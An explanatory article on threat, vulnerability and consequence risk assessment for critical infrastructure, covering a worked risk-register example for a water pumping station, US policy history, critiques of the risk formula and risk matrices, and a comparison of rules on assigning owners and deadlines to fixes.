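# Threat, vulnerability and consequence risk assessment: owners, deadlines and follow-through

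## From risk assessment to assigned action

Threat, vulnerability and consequence risk assessment is a method for deciding which weaknesses in an important or dangerous system to fix first. An assessor works out what could cause harm, which weaknesses would let it happen and how bad the result would be, then ranks the risks. Governments apply the method to critical infrastructure, the systems a country cannot easily do without, such as power, water, transport and communications.

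The Congressional Research Service's *Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a 2007 review for the US Congress, compared versions of the method from the electricity, port, and oil and gas industries. Most followed roughly the same order. The analyst lists the assets and picks out the critical ones, describes the threats, assesses how vulnerable each critical asset is to each threat, and determines the risk. The analyst then identifies ways to reduce the risk and ranks them by priority. The sequence ends before anyone is assigned to carry out these measures or given a deadline.

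### The terms

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has an official vocabulary for this work. DHS (2008) collected more than 550 entries, often with conflicting definitions, from its own offices and from policy documents, and settled on a lexicon of 73 core terms.

A threat is a person, group, event or system that could cause harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit, and a consequence is the harm that follows if that happens. DHS counts deaths, financial losses and "mission consequences", where an organisation can no longer do its job. Its example is a city that cannot guarantee clean drinking water after an earthquake.

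Likelihood is an estimate of how probable an event is, in words ("medium") or in numbers. For an attack, DHS splits it into the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt succeeds. In calculations, analysts call the first number "threat" and the second "vulnerability", so each word has two meanings. For example, "threat" can mean a resentful former employee or the 5% chance that he attempts an attack this year.

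The level of risk combines likelihood with consequence, most simply by multiplying them. Mitigation is any measure that lowers the threat, the vulnerability or the consequence, and residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards. DHS illustrates this with a site where extra patrols make trespassers less likely but the outside doors are still unlocked.

### Adversaries and accidents

Security risk comes from an adversary, who chooses whether, where and how to attack. Safety risk comes from equipment failure and human error. DHS similarly distinguishes a threat, which is directed at a target, from a hazard, which is not, but its definition of threat also includes natural occurrences, which nobody directs. The broad sense is more convenient because people downstream of a pumping station lose their water whether an intruder or a burnt-out motor stops the pumps.

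The difference between natural hazards and adversaries matters most in estimating likelihood. Past floods are a fair guide to future floods, but for an attack the analyst has to judge the adversary's intent and capability, usually from limited information. The Congressional Research Service describes how the US Coast Guard did this. A panel of experts considered 600 combinations of 12 modes of attack and 50 potential targets, set aside those it did not find credible, and gave each of the rest one of five threat levels. The procedure is orderly, but it still relies largely on expert opinion.

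Adversaries also respond to the fix. Replacing a worn bearing in one pump doesn't affect the bearings in the next town, but better security at one site may send the attacker to another, an effect that DHS lists under risk transfer. An assessor may then correctly record a lower risk at the first site even though the risk to the region may not have fallen.

### A shared password at a pumping station

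In an invented example, a water company runs a pumping station that supplies 30,000 people. On 2 March 2026 an assessor finds that everybody who logs in to the station's control system, the computer that starts and stops the pumps, uses the same password. Eleven operators know it, and so do a maintenance contractor's technicians, who log in over a remote link. The company last changed the password in 2019, and four people who know it have since left. Operators share it so that whoever is on duty can log in quickly when an alarm sounds at night.

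The assessor is considering the threat from a former employee or contractor with a grudge, or a criminal who gets the password from one of them. The vulnerability is the password together with the remote link, which lets an intruder reach the pumps without visiting the site. The consequence depends on how long a loss lasts as much as on its size, since a small loss that continues for a long time can do more harm than a large one that the owner quickly repairs. The local reservoir holds about nine hours of supply, so if an intruder only stops the pumps, the company should have time to restart them before the water runs out. An intruder who damages the pumps could leave the district without water for a week.

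The shared account is a safety problem too. If an operator enters a wrong pressure by mistake, the log shows only the shared account, and the company cannot find out who made the error or why.

The assessor rates the likelihood medium, the consequence high and the level of risk high. These ratings complete the assessment but do not stop the password from working.

To get the finding acted on, the company enters it in its risk register, which lists its risks, their owners, the planned fixes and their status. The company keeps the register because it wants the fix done, though US federal agencies are required to keep a comparable record of known security weaknesses. A complete entry might look like this.

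| Field | Entry | What the company loses if the field is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 2 March 2026. The control system accepts one password that all operators and the contractor share, at the panel and over the remote link. | Any way to tell later which problem the work should have removed |
| Threat | Former staff or contractors with a grudge; criminals who get the password from them | A reason to prefer one fix to another: a stronger fence would not stop these people |
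| Vulnerability | Shared password, the same since 2019; remote link open at all hours | The thing to fix |
| Consequence | Up to a week without water for 30,000 people | A sense of how much money and trouble the fix deserves |
| Level of risk | High (likelihood medium, consequence high) | The finding's place in the queue |
| Mitigation | Individual accounts with a second login check; a sealed emergency password for night alarms; remote link off except on request | Agreement on what the work is |
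| Expected residual risk | Low. A criminal could still trick one operator out of a login. | A basis for judging whether the fix goes far enough |
| Risk owner | Head of Supply (at present Ruth Pellow) | Someone who can release money and staff, and who must answer if the work stops |
| Action owner | Colin Marsh, control engineer | Someone with the job on his own list |
| Milestone 1 | By 30 April 2026: new shared password; remote link off except on request | A quick cut in the risk, and early warning of delay |
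| Milestone 2 | By 30 September 2026: individual accounts working; shared account gone | An end date, without which the stopgap becomes permanent |
| Evidence for closure | A tester from outside Marsh's team tries both shared passwords, at the panel and remotely, and fails. The account list matches the staff list. | The difference between a working fix and a report of one |
| Closure decision | Head of Internal Audit | A check by someone with no stake in finishing |
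| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the equipment changes | Notice that the weakness has come back |
| Status | Open. Marsh met milestone 1 on 24 April. | A quick way to see whether the work is late |
| Risk acceptance | None. It would need the Managing Director's signature, a reason, a stopgap and an expiry date. | A record of who decided to leave the risk alone |

The register lists both Marsh and Pellow because the fix needs both of them. Marsh can set up accounts, but he needs Pellow to make the contractor accept new login rules, pay for overtime or take the station offline for a day. If Marsh were listed alone, the fix would stall at the first step that needs her approval, and listing only Pellow would leave it waiting until she remembered to ask somebody to do it.

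The April milestone is there because a single September deadline would leave the 2019 password in use all summer. Changing the password ends access for the four leavers at once. Pellow can also see from the milestone, five months before the final deadline, whether Marsh has time for the job.

Closure is the decision that the fix is complete. An outside tester tries the old password before the entry is closed, because Marsh could easily delete the account on the main controller and forget the panel in the pump hall. If he closed the entry himself, he would probably believe the fix was complete and be unlikely to notice what he had missed.

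The company may also decide to leave the password unchanged, for example because it plans to replace the whole control system in 2027 and does not want to pay for the work twice. In that case, a formal risk acceptance replaces the two milestones. The Managing Director signs a statement of the risk and the reason for accepting it, orders a temporary measure such as switching off the remote link, and sets an expiry date for the acceptance. After that date, the company must fix the problem or sign a new acceptance.

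DHS uses the term more loosely, for any "explicit or implicit decision" not to act on a risk. By that standard, a company that knowingly lets the entry sit for two years may also have accepted the risk, but it has no record of who decided, or whether anyone did. The stricter sense, a recorded decision by an authorised person, is therefore the useful one for checking whether fixes get done.

### Who answers, and what the date means

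A company could enter a person (Ruth Pellow), a post (Head of Supply) or a department (Operations) in the owner field. The choice makes quite a difference when an action falls behind schedule.

Listing both a post and its current holder as the owner of a risk, as in the table, avoids most of the problems of listing a person, a post or a department alone, provided that someone keeps the name up to date. Colleagues can telephone a named person, who knows that she is in the register, but if she left in June and the entry still lists her, the risk has no owner. If the entry lists only the post, whoever becomes Head of Supply takes over the password problem, but the post may fall vacant or go to a stand-in who thinks the old risks are someone else's responsibility. A department remains when staff leave, but if forty people work in Operations, each can reasonably assume that a colleague is dealing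 with the password problem, and nobody in particular has to explain why the April milestone slipped.

Dates can also mislead, because some are deadlines and others are only review dates. A deadline is the date by which something at the station must have changed. If the shared account still exists after that date, Marsh is late. A review date only commits somebody to look at the entry again. Pellow could review the password on time every quarter for three years and write "still open" each time, without the password ever changing. A register with a date in every row may therefore contain no deadlines, so a reader has to check what is supposed to have happened by each date.

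### Where the requirement came from

The idea that an assessment should lead to assigned and dated work is older than DHS. President Clinton set it out on 22 May 1998 in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive NSC-63* (1998), or PDD-63, which aimed to protect US critical infrastructure from serious deliberate attack within five years. The directive called for a vulnerability assessment of each sector at risk, followed by a recommended remedial plan that had to identify timelines for implementation, responsibilities and funding.

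The word "recommended" limits this considerably. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and Clinton preferred that they take part voluntarily, with regulation only where the market failed. Federal agencies got firmer orders. Each had 180 days to write a plan for its own systems and two years from the date of the directive to carry it out.

Clinton assigned responsibility to agencies, posts and individuals. The Environmental Protection Agency as a whole was responsible for water supply, and each agency's Chief Information Officer was responsible for information assurance. Each lead agency also had to designate "one individual of Assistant Secretary rank or higher" to work with its sector. A National Coordinator was to oversee the effort and report every year on progress against the milestones, but could not direct the departments.

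The effort fell behind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Gilmore Commission, a panel that Congress chartered to assess terrorist threats, reported in December 2000 that implementation was incomplete and that there was no overall national strategy. The National Coordinator had too many other duties and no authority over programmes or budgets. In the pumping station example, this would be like naming an owner who could not release the money.

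After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created DHS and made it responsible for assessing threats and vulnerabilities together, setting priorities, writing a national plan and recommending protective measures. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2007 that neither the act nor related strategies defined threat, vulnerability or risk. In June 2006, DHS published its first National Infrastructure Protection Plan, which explained its method much more fully. A later edition came out in 2013.

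The 2008 DHS lexicon supplied the missing definitions only for risk assessment. It defined a risk management plan as a document that identifies risks and specifies the chosen actions, so a plan can meet the definition without including any names or dates. The lexicon has no entries for risk owner, milestone or closure.

President Biden revised the policy on 30 April 2024 with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), or NSM-22. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) says the memorandum made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordination and put a federal department or agency in charge of risk in each of 16 sectors. The Secretary also had to give the President a national risk management plan every two years, according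 to WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information. The first was due in 2025 and would replace the 2013 plan, according to *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinates this work.

It is unclear how much of NSM-22 remains in effect. In March 2025 DHS ended arrangements through which government and companies had coordinated since 2006, and directed federal bodies to pass most infrastructure risk management to the states. Days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which also shifted responsibility toward the states. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the detailed policies for carrying out the order were still unavailable. It is also unclear whether the administration has formally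 rescinded NSM-22 or whether the 2025 plan was ever released.

MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that on 26 October 2026 CISA released a strategy that gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrates on the infrastructure whose failure would do most harm. The agency will also help the White House build a National Risk Register. CISA gave itself 60 days to begin reviewing its services, 180 to deliver an implementation approach and 365 to report on progress, but none of these deadlines requires a particular weakness to be fixed.

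## The logic and limits of the risk formula

The assessor at the pumping station combined a medium likelihood with a high consequence to get a high level of risk. That step is based on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and risk analysts disagree sharply about when it is safe to use. The dispute matters in practice because the level of risk helps determine how soon a finding gets money and an owner.

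### Three questions and a product

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers with a list. Each line is a "triplet" of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

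Since nobody can think of every scenario, they added a last line for everything else, with a probability of its own.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. A certain loss of $1m and a 1% chance of losing $100m both multiply out to $1m, but a company with $20m in the bank would survive losing $1m and may not survive losing $100m. They preferred a curve that shows the chance of losing at least a given amount. Because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies, they used a family of curves.

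The formula that DHS favoured reduces risk to an average loss per year. It multiplies the yearly chance of an attack (threat) by the chance that the attack succeeds (vulnerability) and by the expected loss from a successful attack (consequence). *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) derives a general formula of much the same shape for natural and human-caused hazards, in which each term has a clear meaning.

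Two invented sites show the arithmetic.

| Site | Threat (attacks a year) | Vulnerability | Consequence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.5 | $100m | $1.0m a year |
| B | 0.05 | 0.1 | $150m | $0.75m a year |

B attracts more attacks and would lose more in a successful one, but its defences stop nine attacks in ten, so A ranks first. Neither site's loss in any single year will be close to its score. On these numbers, A loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100m in the other.

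The formula works best on floods, because each part has data or physics behind it and analysts can check their predictions against real floods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, traces the formula's use to nineteenth-century forecasts of flood risk on the Thames. The threat is the yearly chance of a given river flow, which engineers estimate from past records. The vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at the resulting water level, and the consequence is the damage to the buildings behind it.

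The Council's committee noted that an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10, or more, is not uncommon in mature assessments. If the estimates for A and B could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, A's expected loss is between $0.33m and $3m a year and B's is between $0.25m and $2.25m. These ranges overlap so much that ranking A above B is little better than a guess.

### When the attacker moves

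Suppose the owner of both sites improves the defences at A and cuts its vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.1. A's expected loss falls from $1.0m to $0.2m a year, and the total for the two sites from $1.75m to $0.95m.

This calculation assumes that attackers keep targeting A at the old rate. If they all go to B instead, B's threat rises from 0.05 to 0.07 and its expected loss to 0.07 × 0.1 × $150m, or $1.05m a year. That is also the total, since A now contributes nothing. The work was still worth doing, but it saved $0.70m a year instead of the calculated $0.80m. If B belongs to another company, that company's expected losses rise by $0.30m a year because of the work at A.

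Starting with B could have had a much worse result. Halving B's vulnerability to 0.05 should lower the total expected loss to about $1.4m a year. But if B's attackers all move to A, A's expected loss becomes 0.07 × 0.5 × $100m, or $3.5m a year, which is twice the original total for both sites. The loss is so high because an attempt causes an average loss of $50m at A but only $15m at B.

Full displacement is an extreme assumption. A former employee with a grudge against one water company has little reason to attack another, while a criminal looking for a ransom may not care which company pays it. The formula has no term for how readily an attacker would switch targets.

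### When the factors depend on each other

Even if no attacker moves, multiplying can give the wrong answer. Suppose the assessor at the pumping station does not know whether any of the four people who left still has both a grudge and a working password, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. If one does, the chance of an attack this year is 0.1 and the chance that it succeeds is 0.9. If none does, the chances are 0.01 and 0.1.

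The correct method is to multiply threat by vulnerability within each state and then average the products. The products are 0.09 and 0.001, and their mean is 0.0455, so with $100m at stake the expected loss is $4.55m a year. Averaging first is a tempting shortcut, but it gives an average threat of 0.055 and an average vulnerability of 0.5, whose product is 0.0275, for an expected loss of only $2.75m.

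The shortcut fails because attacks come mostly when the station is weak. The formula should use the station's vulnerability when it is attacked, which is about 0.83 (0.0455 divided by 0.055). The shortcut instead uses 0.5, the station's average vulnerability whether or not anyone attacks. This error can also change the ranking. Another site with the same money at stake and a true 0.035 chance of a successful attack would rank above the pumping station, although that site's risk is lower.

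An analyst who sees that the factors depend on each other can correct for it, and the National Research Council accepts that estimates which capture this dependence can still be multiplied. The dependence is easy to miss when different people estimate each factor, and DHS did divide its infrastructure analyses into separate threat, vulnerability and consequence components. The committee thought that feedback, where a choice about one factor changes another, was a harder problem. If better defences at A change the threat at B, no single set of numbers describes the situation both before and after the defences improve.

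### From numbers to a matrix

Many organisations never write down a probability. They use a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood rating and a consequence rating into a level of risk. The invented example below includes numerical bands, although many matrices give only words.

| Chance of a successful attack each year | Loss under $10m (low) | Loss of $10m to $100m (medium) | Loss over $100m (high) |
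|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.1 (high) | Medium | High | High |
| 0.01 to 0.1 (medium) | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 0.01 (low) | Low | Low | Medium |

Such a matrix is attractive because a group of engineers can complete it in an afternoon and a manager can read it at a glance. But each cell covers a wide range of risks. The matrix rates a 0.09 annual chance of losing $90m as medium, with an expected loss of $8.1m a year. It gives the same rating to a 0.011 annual chance of losing $11m, with an expected loss of about $0.12m a year, roughly one sixty-seventh as much.

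The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 0.011 chance of losing $101m rates high because it falls just inside the last column. Its expected loss is only $1.1m a year, yet it ranks above the $8.1m risk.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, studied these defects mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of his examples, which applies a US military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top rating for frequency, and the larger spill gets the worse rating for severity, so it ranks higher overall, even though the smaller spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. The example assumes that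 harm depends on the total amount of fuel, but ten pounds in one place might do more damage than many small drips.

Cox claims that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix rates a hazard low if both scores are below 0.5 and medium if one is above. Suppose also that each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 has a product of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with scores of 0.7 and 0.05 has a product of 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium. Every hazard rated medium has a smaller product than every hazard rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

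How much this matters depends on the hazards. Cox says in the same paper, as quoted by the publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer, that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and consequence rise together. He adds that the opposite pattern may be common in practice. Accidents often follow it. For example, small spills usually outnumber large ones.

Verbal ratings make the problem worse, because two assessors may mean different things by "medium". Cox showed that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risks, though it would take experiments to find out how often real assessors do so.

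### Cox's objections and Ezell's defence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that multiplying the numbers, an alternative to a crude matrix, has serious problems of its own. His examples came from a framework that DHS was using to prioritize infrastructure protection. He objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its components, as in the pumping station's two states. He also found the three numbers subjective and ambiguous.

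He also objects that the resulting risks do not add up properly. If each of two pumping stations can supply a whole district alone, losing one does little harm, but losing both cuts off the district's water. The sum of their separate scores is therefore almost useless for measuring the danger of an attack on both.

Cox also argued that risk scores cannot tell a defender how best to spend a limited budget. He recommended a two-level calculation instead, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible set of defences and then picks the set whose response does the defender the least harm. Suppose the owner of sites A and B can afford only one of the two improvements, and the attacker wants to do the most expected damage. If the owner strengthens A, the attacker goes to B and the expected loss is $1.05m a year. If the owner strengthens B, the attacker goes to A and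 the expected loss is $3.5m a year. The owner should therefore strengthen A, which the simple ranking also recommended. But the ranking did not consider the attacker's response, so it was right partly by luck. The two-level method also depends on a judgement, because it has to assume what the attacker wants.

Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" (quoted in Brown and Cox, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, 2011). They treated every probability as conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and saw no fundamental difference in this respect between a terrorist and an earthquake.

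This view is reasonable, because a defender has to spend the budget on something and can only act on what they know. Kaplan and Garrick had also treated probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge, and they argued that people need it precisely when data are scarce.

But Kaplan and Garrick also concluded that risk depends on who is looking. In their example, some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said there was no risk in reaching into it, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Only the defender's side has a view of the risk from an earthquake, but an attacker has his own view of the risk and acts on it.

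### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox based their reply on this difference. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns of the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too hard, so he chooses the middle one and the ranking turns out wrong. If he instead chooses the attack the experts think most likely to succeed, the ranking turns out right, but it would have done so even if the experts had used random numbers.

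The trouble remains even if the defender keeps the analysis secret. In another of their examples, an attacker can strike one of two port cities. Both sides believe an attack would succeed with probability 0.6 at the easier port and 0.3 at the harder one. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both ports lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000.

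The best way to divide the budget between the two ports depends on how much the attacker can find out beforehand, which the defender may not know. The usual analysis predicts an attack on the easier port and puts the whole budget there, which saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). If the attacker can learn nothing useful beforehand, this is the better choice, because light protection at both ports saves only 480,000. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on the easier port would work, and tries the harder port if it would not, light protection at both saves 576,000 because it also helps when the attacker switches. Heavy protection at the easier port still saves 540,000 in that case.

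Records of past attacks may not solve the problem. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical history in which two groups of attackers carry out two types of attack, here called X and Y.

| Attackers | Type X: successes | Type Y: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

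Both groups succeed about twice as often with Y as with X. X looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row concludes that he is four times as vulnerable to X and spends his money there. If better defences against X push attackers toward Y, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

Ezell answered in a letter, and Brown and Cox (2011) set out his points and replied to them in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell said that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider information that terrorists have but analysts lack. He also objected that toy examples do not show that the proposed methods would work at full scale, and they answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

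Ezell also pointed to a US military research project on forecasting political crises, which had a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox cited an evaluation which found that simple models could come close to that figure largely by predicting that the last outcome would be repeated. Such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict, which is what a defender most needs to know about.

Brown and Cox make the stronger logical argument. An analyst's probability, however carefully judged, can be a poor guide to what a better-informed attacker will do, but their examples do not show how often this happens. They are right that nobody had shown the formula to beat random choice, but neither of their articles tests their own methods against real attacks. In practice the formula may often rank risks tolerably well, and anyone who relies on it for terrorism ought to have evidence that it does.

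### The 2010 review

A National Research Council committee looked for that evidence in six of DHS's risk models and processes, covering natural hazards, infrastructure, grants and biological terrorism, among other things. It found the division into threat, vulnerability and consequence suitable for breaking risk down and organising information, and judged the natural hazard models near the state of the art. Outside natural disasters, however, it found no DHS method yet adequate to support decisions, because the methods' validity and reliability were untested.

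A method is valid if its results match what happens in the world, and reliable if repeating the analysis gives similar results. A method may be valid even if no one has tested it. Flood analysts can check for both validity and reliability, but terrorist attacks are so rare that a bad model could go uncorrected for decades, so the committee asked for better documentation and outside peer review.

The National Research Council committee could not establish how DHS combined its numbers, since DHS sometimes multiplied them and sometimes added them. The choice can change how sites rank. On a scale of 1 to 5, a site that scores 5, 5 and 1 ranks above a site that scores 3, 3 and 3 if the analyst adds the scores (11 to 9), but below it if the analyst multiplies them (25 to 27). In some grant programmes, DHS had also cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 so that the results would depend less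 on uncertain assumptions about attackers. The committee wanted DHS to state the uncertainty openly instead of reducing the weight.

The committee was also sceptical of complicated models. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey was happy with a terrorism model it had begun developing, but the committee found the model needlessly complex and insufficiently validated. DHS's model of biological terrorism required more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support.

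The committee advised DHS to stop writing "Risk = T × V × C" and to write "Risk = f(T,V,C)", which means only that risk depends on the three factors in some way. It recommended models in which the attacker responds to defences, and advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single score. It said that "only low confidence" was appropriate in most of DHS's risk analyses until the department dealt with the problems. The review describes the methods of 2010, so it can't establish how good later methods are. It is still fair to judge a new scoring system by the review's standard of whether anyone has checked the scores against outcomes.

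### Which fixes get owners first

A risk score ranks problems but doesn't show a manager which fix to choose. Suppose a $10m rebuild of site A would cut its vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.1, while a $50,000 change to its logins would cut it from 0.5 to 0.4. If attackers do not switch targets, the rebuild reduces risk by $0.8m a year and the login change by $0.2m, so the login change removes fifty times as much risk per dollar. Site A's current score of $1.0m a year is the same whichever fix is considered, so it cannot show this difference. Brown and Cox also criticize the formula for leaving out how much risk each possible action would remove for its cost.

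The logins are a good choice even if the score is badly wrong. If A's true risk were only a tenth of the estimate, they would still save $20,000 a year and pay for themselves in two and a half years. Someone should own that job at once, without waiting for the analysts to agree. For the rebuild, an error of a factor of three in either direction could make it worth $2.4m a year or less than $0.3m, so better estimates are worth paying for because they could change the decision. Changing the 2019 password at the pumping station is plainly cheap, like the logins, and would deserve its April milestone whether the matrix rated it medium or high.

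A site should still have a risk owner if its score is low only because nobody has attacked it yet. Suppose a third site, C, has a threat of 0.001, a vulnerability of 0.9 and a consequence of $200m. Its expected loss is $0.18m a year, which ranks it well behind A and B. If stronger defences at A send all of A's attackers to C, C's expected loss rises to $3.78m a year. C may not need an expensive fix this year, but its owner needs to know when the work at A is finished and then have C assessed again.

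## What rules require on owners and dates

Whether site C has an owner depends partly on the law. Most rules for dangerous or important systems require some form of risk assessment, but far fewer require the organisation to give each fix an owner and a date.

A rule can require ownership at two levels. Programme-level ownership means one senior person is responsible for all of an organisation's safety or security work, while fix-level ownership means somebody is responsible for one specific fix. The water company could meet a programme-level rule by putting its Managing Director in charge of cyber security, even if nobody had the job of removing the shared password. To meet a fix-level rule, it would have to assign that job to a named person, such as Colin Marsh.

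### Twelve sets of rules, five questions

US federal agencies protect their computer systems under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them how to report weaknesses, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, the catalogue of safeguards they use.

Electricity companies follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. CIP-003 covers how companies manage cyber security, CIP-010 covers changes and weaknesses in computer systems, and CIP-014 covers physical attacks on the most critical substations.

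Three more US rules are in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which covers plants with large quantities of toxic, explosive or flammable chemicals. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulates offshore oil and gas operators under *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, charter operators and aircraft manufacturers under *Safety Management Systems*, usually known as Part 5.

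US water utilities have duties under section 2013 of America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. The UK government manages its own risks with a Treasury guide, the Orange Book. The EU's NIS2 directive covers cyber security in important sectors, and an implementing regulation of October 2024 adds detail for cloud companies and other digital providers. The EU's critical entities directive covers other threats to essential services, from floods to sabotage.

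| Rule | Must it assess threat, vulnerability and consequence? | Must it name a person? | Must each fix have a date? | Must it prove completion? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal IT (FISMA, OMB, NIST SP 800-53) | Yes | Programme: a senior security officer. Fix: an office is enough | Yes, with milestones | Yes, with a test | Inspector general, every year |
| Electricity, CIP-003-9 | No | Programme: yes, by name. Fix: no | No | No | NERC's regional bodies |
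| Electricity, CIP-010-4 | Vulnerability only | No | One date for the whole action plan | Must record the status of each item | NERC's regional bodies |
| Electricity, CIP-014-3 | Yes | No | A timeline for improvements | No separate proof | Outside reviewer for the plan; NERC's regional bodies |
| Chemical plants, 29 CFR 1910.119 | Hazards and consequences | No | Yes, in a written schedule | Must document it | The employer, every three years; OSHA |
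| Offshore drilling, 30 CFR 250 Subpart S | Hazards and consequences | Programme: yes. Fix: name and job title, for audit deficiencies | A schedule, for audit deficiencies | Must show records on request | Accredited auditor, every three years; BSEE "may verify" |
| Aviation, 14 CFR Part 5 | Severity and likelihood of hazards | Programme: accountable executive. Fix: no | No | Must assess whether controls work | FAA |
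| US water, section 2013 | Attacks, natural hazards and resilience | No | No | No | EPA receives a certificate |
| UK government, Orange Book and lead departments | Likelihood and impact | Programme: accounting officer. National risk: a department. Fix: "should" | "Should" | "Should" monitor | Internal audit; National Audit Office |
| EU, NIS2 directive | Likelihood and severity of incidents | Programme: the management body | "Without undue delay" | If the authority asks | National authority |
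| EU, digital providers' regulation | Yes | Fix: whoever is responsible | Yes | Must monitor the work | National authority |
| EU, critical entities directive | Yes | A liaison officer only | If the authority sets one | If the authority asks | National authority |

### What the assessment has to include

The EU's critical entities directive comes closest to the full method. It defines a risk assessment as an analysis of threats, vulnerabilities and hazards, together with an evaluation of the loss or disruption they could cause. NIST's catalogue similarly requires a federal agency to identify a system's vulnerabilities and the threats to it, then determine how likely harm is and how large it would be.

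CIP-014 starts with the consequence. The owner of a transmission network identifies which substations could destabilise the wider grid if an attacker destroyed them. The standard calls this step a risk assessment, although it assumes that the attack succeeds. The owner then evaluates threats and vulnerabilities only at those substations, using the history of attacks on similar sites and any intelligence warnings. This order is sensible because the probability of an attack is harder to estimate than vulnerability or consequence, and the owner can identify the critical substations without it.

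FERC approved a new version, CIP-014-4, on 10 September 2026 (FERC, *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting*, 2026). *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), by Ontario's electricity system operator, IESO, attributes the change to companies assessing their substations inconsistently, in some cases without enough technical study to justify the result. Companies will have to document their methods and consider nearby facilities when they evaluate an attack. These requirements address part of Cox's objection that risks do not simply add up.

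According to IESO, the duties on threats, vulnerabilities, security plans and outside review stay the same in substance. The new version therefore improves the estimate of consequences but does not assign an owner to any fix. A draft of NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025) allowed about 24 months before the standard took effect. If the final plan is similar, CIP-014-3 will apply until about 2028.

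The chemical and offshore rules are about accidents. A chemical plant's team must consider the hazards of the process, previous incidents, human factors and what would happen if the controls failed. It must evaluate the possible effects on employees, but only qualitatively, and it need not estimate likelihood. The required topics don't include deliberate attack, so a plant could apparently comply without considering an attack by a disgruntled former employee. Part 5 defines risk as a combination of predicted severity and likelihood, but it too addresses hazards rather than adversaries.

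Section 2013 requires water utilities to consider both "malevolent acts" and natural hazards, and to assess the resilience of their pipes, treatment works and computer systems. Many utilities use J100, a seven-step standard from the American Water Works Association that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, so the criticisms of that formula described above also apply to J100. The standard is voluntary, and the Act does not oblige utilities to follow its recommendations for managing risks.

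### One person for the whole programme

An electricity company must identify its CIP Senior Manager by name and record any change within 30 days. That manager must approve the company's cyber security policies at least once every 15 months. NERC's *CIP-003-11* (2024), a draft of a later version, also includes this duty.

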